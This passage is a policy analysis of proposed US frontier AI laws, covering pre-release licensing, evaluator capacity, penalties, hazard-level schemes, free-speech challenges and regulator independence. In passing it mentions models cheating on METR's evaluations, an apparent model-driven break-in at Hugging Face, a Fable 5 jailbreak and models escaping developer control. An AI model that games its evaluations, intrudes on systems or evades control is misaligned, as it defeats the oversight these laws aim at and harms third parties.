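Suppose Larkfield wants to sell Heron on 1 May and the evaluators have not finished. Under the MONITOR Act, Larkfield could not sell it. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing system and see it as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Under the FRONTIER Act, Larkfield could sell Heron unless the government had ordered it not to. A slow regulator would therefore cost developers money under MONITOR, but could expose the public to a model that had not been fully tested under FRONTIER.

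The SAFE AI Act would have government staff test a model before the company uses it internally and again before release. Testing only before release would miss incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. The United States already stations inspectors at nuclear power plants and in slaughterhouses. Evaluators working inside Larkfield could see each checkpoint as it appeared instead of waiting for the company to send it.

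The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If courts read that liability as strict, Hugging Face could then have sought damages from OpenAI without showing that OpenAI had been careless.

The SAFE draft also goes beyond designation by letting CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or the resources the company puts into developing them. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these limits, along with a power to require human oversight, would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs such as computing power looks enforceable. A limit on capability growth would need a much steadier measure than METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which depended heavily on how METR counted cheating.

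Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, but the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would begin almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in June 2027, routine testing would start in December 2028. Until then, the Secretary would have the emergency power but not the evaluators who could advise when to use it. Officials were in roughly the same position when they acted against Fable 5.

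### How the FRONTIER Act changed

Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, began with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft published in June. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later, on 23 July. In November Trahan revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, though she was still talking to him.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* used the familiar threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, then sorted developers into tiers by revenue and spending. *Obernolte, Trahan introduce bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, argues that tying coverage to large research budgets spares smaller companies needless paperwork. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour a similar company-based criterion.

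The July version provided for two private checks. A licensed organisation would assess whether a very large developer's safety plan, if followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. A third-party auditor would certify that a large developer was following its own plan. Both checks assess the company, and neither determines whether a particular model has crossed a threshold, which the NSA is supposed to determine under the June order. A company could pass both checks and still release a model with an ability it had not foreseen in its plan.

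Emergency orders were meant to cover that case. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the Commerce Secretary could have suspended or restricted a model, including one used only inside the company. The post mainly criticises the bill for doing little to set up the office that would do the work. Emergency powers are hard to use well without staff who can recognise when they are needed.

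The bill's effect on state law has changed most. The July version would have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The revised bill would not override stronger state laws. LawAI had urged Congress to reject the June draft but thought a similar bill with narrower limits on the states and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The change probably made Republican support harder to win, since Obernolte has long wanted federal law to replace state AI laws.

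Senators were negotiating a different bargain in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state laws. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles of her own in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). She is in line to chair the committee in January, so her view of that bargain may matter more than the September draft.

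### What penalty would be large enough?

The June draft set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In the earlier example, Larkfield earned $30 million more by launching Heron without a review. Even if the government were certain to impose it, a single $1 million fine would leave Larkfield $29 million ahead. If officials caught only half of violations, the fine would have to exceed $60 million to make skipping the review unprofitable.

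The European Union can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $2 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $60 million. The SAFE AI Act would also include civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

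The power to stop sales probably matters more to the largest companies than any fine, because losing sales of a flagship product such as Fable 5 is costly even without a penalty.

### OpenAI's deadline

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the same week as the executive order, OpenAI proposed making evaluation by CAISI compulsory for the most capable models, without giving CAISI power to block a release. Developers would have to wait for the evaluation before releasing a model, but only until a deadline.

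In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the deadline makes the strength of this gate depend on CAISI's capacity. CAISI needs enough testers to finish a serious evaluation in time and warn the public or Congress about what it found. Otherwise, the deadline passes and the developer has still met its legal duty.

A simple model shows how much capacity matters. If frontier models arrive at random at the recent rate of two a month, and CAISI can fully test two a month, the chance that more than two arrive in a given month is:

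1 − *e*<sup>−2</sup>(1 + 2 + 2) ≈ 32%

With capacity for three models, CAISI's chance of being overrun in a given month falls to about 14%, and with capacity for four, to about 5%. It would therefore need enough testers for about twice the average workload to keep up in all but one month in 20. The real chances of being overrun are probably higher, because companies tend to time their launches in response to one another.

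Deadlines can also affect the quality of decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs the Food and Drug Administration approved shortly before its deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs, although the agency disputed their data. Congress could let CAISI extend a deadline once, for a fixed period, if CAISI named the result that needed more testing. The developer would then have a date to plan around but would not benefit from submitting a model when CAISI was busy.

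OpenAI's plan still improves on the June order in one respect, because a company could not gain a lead over its rivals by refusing testing. It also suits a government that doubts its own tests, because officials could only publish a warning, which does less damage if it is wrong than keeping a product off the market. But a warning gives little protection if the developer ignores it and attackers are among the model's customers.

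### Anthropic's aviation comparison

Anthropic has compared the regime it wants with aviation safety regulation. Before airlines can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer has to show the Federal Aviation Administration that the design meets the agency's standards.

Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers, the government could block a model only if it showed that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Politico obtained the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms.

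Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each laboratory and its models. The laboratories could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment. An evaluator who saw signs of such a risk in the first week of a two-month assessment might therefore not have to report it for weeks.

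The standard for blocking is demanding. It is hard to see how officials could have shown that the Fable 5 jailbreak Amazon reported in June posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage. Imminence is especially hard to show with a capability test, because testers can establish what a model can do but usually have no evidence that anyone is about to use it to cause harm.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the draft represents sensible policies the company has promoted openly since June.

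A better defence of the high standard is that a written threshold lets developers know when the government may intervene, which nobody knew in June, and makes it harder for officials to use a safety power against a company they dislike. Anthropic has obvious reasons to want that protection. But a law could provide it by requiring published reasons and quick access to a judge, without making officials wait until a disaster is imminent.

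### Who should write the standards?

Dean Ball wants accredited private auditors to check the leading developers. In 2025 he proposed that government license private bodies to set and enforce standards, and that developers who joined get some protection from lawsuits when customers misuse their models. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a similar case for the FRONTIER Act. It argues that detailed standards in a statute would go out of date, and that specialist firms have more expertise and capacity than a regulator and compete with one another. Under the act, Commerce would set the conditions for a licence and step in only if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

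Competition between auditors could lower standards as easily as raise them, because a developer that chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one. The July bill would have increased this danger. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, it would have given licensed organisations broad immunity from lawsuits over the harms they assess, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Some immunity may be necessary, since few insurers would cover an auditor against the cost of a major cyberattack. But a careless auditor would then have little to fear except losing its licence, so the regulator would have to check auditors' work closely.

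ARI and groups including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies insisted in their September letter to Senate leaders that the government, not the companies, set binding standards. They also wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed. The SAFE AI Act, published two and a half months later, comes closest to meeting both demands. The revised FRONTIER Act meets only the demand about state law, since it has no binding federal safety standards.

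Frontier developers may hire external safety auditors before any law requires them to. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has told developers to do so by 31 December. With no statute behind it, the instruction relies on the same mix of cooperation and implied threats as the June framework, and companies could end up choosing auditors before anyone has decided how to accredit them.

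### Hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a paper from November 2026, proposes replacing a single yes-or-no label with several hazard levels. NIST, the national laboratories and security agencies would define the levels, each with its own required safeguards. The paper draws on two older scales, one for nuclear facilities and one for biology laboratories.

The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories by how far the harm from an accident could reach. An accident at a Category 1 facility could do significant harm outside the site. At Category 2, significant harm could spread across the site, and at Category 3 it would stay close to the accident. For most facilities, staff compare the quantity of each radioactive material, *q*, with a threshold for that material, *t*. The facility falls in the category if:

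*q*<sub>1</sub>/*t*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>2</sub>/*t*<sub>2</sub> + … ≥ 1

A building with 60% of the threshold quantity of one material and 50% of another qualifies because 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which exceeds 1. Active safety equipment, such as ventilation that might fail in an accident, does not lower the total.

Each of the four biosafety levels is a set of precautions covering working practices, equipment and building features. Level 1 is for microbes that do not usually make healthy adults ill, and Level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola, which are often fatal. The right level depends on the work as well as the microbe. During the Covid pandemic, laboratories could test patients' samples at Level 2 but needed Level 3 to grow the virus.

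| | Nuclear hazard categories | Biosafety levels | Levels for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they classify | Facilities | Laboratory precautions, matched to a microbe and a procedure | Models, or uses of a model |
| Evidence | Quantity and type of material | Known effects of the microbe, and how staff handle it | Test scores and expert judgement |
| What changes the hazard | Moving material in or out | Mutation, deliberate alteration, new vaccines or treatments | Further training, new tools, better prompts, cheaper computing |
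| Main purpose of the safeguards | Containment | Containment | Containment, and control of outside users |

The hazard from radioactive material is much more stable than the hazard from an AI model. Half of any quantity of plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years, and a facility manager can weigh what is in the building. Heron could become more dangerous overnight if someone finds a better way to prompt it, even if Larkfield changes nothing. It could also become less dangerous as defenders repair the flaws it can exploit. Biology is a closer comparison because microbes mutate and a new vaccine can make one less dangerous. Still, laboratory staff generally know when they have altered a virus, whereas Larkfield might not learn about the new prompt for months.

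The nuclear formula has no counterpart in AI either. Nobody has shown that a model at 60% of a cyber threshold and 50% of a biology threshold is as dangerous as one that exceeds either. Radiation doses from different materials can be added because they harm the body in comparable ways, but hacking and virology skills can't be added like that. Officials would probably have to assign the model a level for each ability and apply the strictest one.

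A larger difference is that safeguards at nuclear stores and biology laboratories are meant to keep dangerous material inside the building, whereas an AI company earns its money by letting millions of outsiders use its model. The company also has to keep the model's weights from being stolen, so levels borrowed from nuclear safety fit weight security and risky internal experiments quite well. They help less with deciding who may use a model, how closely to monitor users, or whether to publish the weights.

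Three ideas do carry over. Like the nuclear categories, an AI level should ignore safeguards that might fail. Like a biosafety level, it could depend on the activity, so Larkfield might need stricter precautions to run a thousand copies of Heron unsupervised than to let a bank use one. And a mistake would do less damage if it moved a model by one level than if it decided whether the model was designated at all. But a four-level scale has three boundaries, while a single label has one, so more models would fall close enough to a boundary for chance to decide their level.

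Anthropic modelled the AI Safety Levels in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, on biosafety levels. But the company had no formal level for hacking when it withheld Mythos Preview. A national scale would also lack levels for abilities that nobody had thought to list.

### Free speech and due process

A law that requires approval before release would almost certainly face a First Amendment challenge. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require government permission to publish. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that encryption source code was protected speech and that the government's licensing rule for it was a prior restraint. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the court decided it again. In 2000, another appeals court agreed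 in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is speech, but held that judges could also consider what the code does when run.

Defenders of licensing can point to that second part. Heron's weights are billions of numbers that no person can read, and the government would be regulating their ability to break into networks, whatever ideas they might express. Courts apply a more lenient test to rules aimed at conduct than to rules aimed at a message. In 2025, early in a lawsuit against the company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The question is unsettled, and higher courts may rule differently.

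The answer could also depend on how a company releases its model. Larkfield sells access to Heron from its own servers, which looks like an ordinary commercial service. A researcher who posts weights online for anyone to study has a stronger claim to be publishing. A licensing law would therefore be harder to defend for open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse, than for closed models, which the government can restrict later anyway.

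Even when the government may lawfully require permits, its procedures must be fair. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for events in parks, the Supreme Court required standards clear enough to guide the official's decision and allow a court to review it. If judges applied that requirement to AI, a secret threshold would be hard to reconcile with it. Congress could address this by listing the relevant capabilities in the statute and classifying only the test tasks.

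A company keeps its right to answer the government's case even when national security is at stake. The president had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. In an appeal over Heron, Larkfield could likewise see the unclassified findings and respond to them, while a judge would read the classified ones in private. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "due process" alongside strong oversight, but how much that protects companies will depend on the details of the appeal.

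Congress could at least remove one weakness of the June interventions by passing a statute written for frontier models. Officials had to stretch export-control law to cover a customer's use of a chatbot. With such a statute, judges would not have to decide whether export-control law covers that use.

### Delay and cost

The administration's supporters worry that compulsory review would help China. UK AISI found that the best Chinese open model was about five months behind the frontier in hacking, so a 30-day review would use up about a fifth of that lead. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because developers can keep training the next model while evaluators test the current one, and foreign laboratories that learn from American models' answers would also have to wait. Even 30 days would be too long for a routine update to a model that officials had already tested. A sensible law would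 require only notice for most updates and reserve the full review for models that might have gained a dangerous ability.

Money is a smaller obstacle for the largest companies. A test built from 384 unpublished software flaws might cost $19 million to $38 million, which is 2 to 4% of a year's spending for a developer at Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold. The government could spread that cost across all the developers through fees, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drug companies. A flat fee would be much harder on a small laboratory that built a capable model, so fees should depend on a company's size.

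The Washington Examiner reported that industry has also objected to the auditing and data-sharing rules in the June draft. The objection to data sharing has some force, because a regulator that collected every leading company's test results and safety plans would be an attractive target for foreign spies. It would need to protect them at least as well as the companies do.

### Who would control the regulator?

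All three bills in December would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports and whose Secretary the president can dismiss at will. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the department's AI testing centre were informally answering to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Licensing power in the same department could let a president hold back a critic's model or speed up approval of a supporter's.

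An earlier bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would instead put testing in the Energy Department. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to a programme there before release. The department has the nuclear laboratories and a longer history of handling secrets, and it is less involved in promoting the AI industry. But its Secretary answers to the same president, so moving the testers there would improve their expertise more than their independence.

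Evaluators who work inside a company for years may also come to share its views. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors between power plants partly for this reason. Rotation would be harder in AI because few companies need evaluators. Those companies could also offer good evaluators much better-paid jobs. A waiting period before evaluators may join a company they have tested would help, though it would deter some applicants.

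As another protection against a captured regulator, the June draft by Trahan and Obernolte would have let state attorneys general enforce the law alongside the federal government and, if they chose, receive the confidential results of audits. The federal government would then not have been what the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) calls a "single point of failure". California, for example, could have acted on an audit that found problems even if federal officials preferred to ignore it. But up to 50 more offices would hold sensitive findings about how to misuse the most capable models, so the states would probably need to receive the evaluators' conclusions without the technical details.

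The July bill would have exempted assessment reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which Protect Democracy is using to seek the White House framework. Binding designation could therefore leave the public knowing no more than it does now, unless Congress also required the regulator to publish its decisions and the reasons for them.
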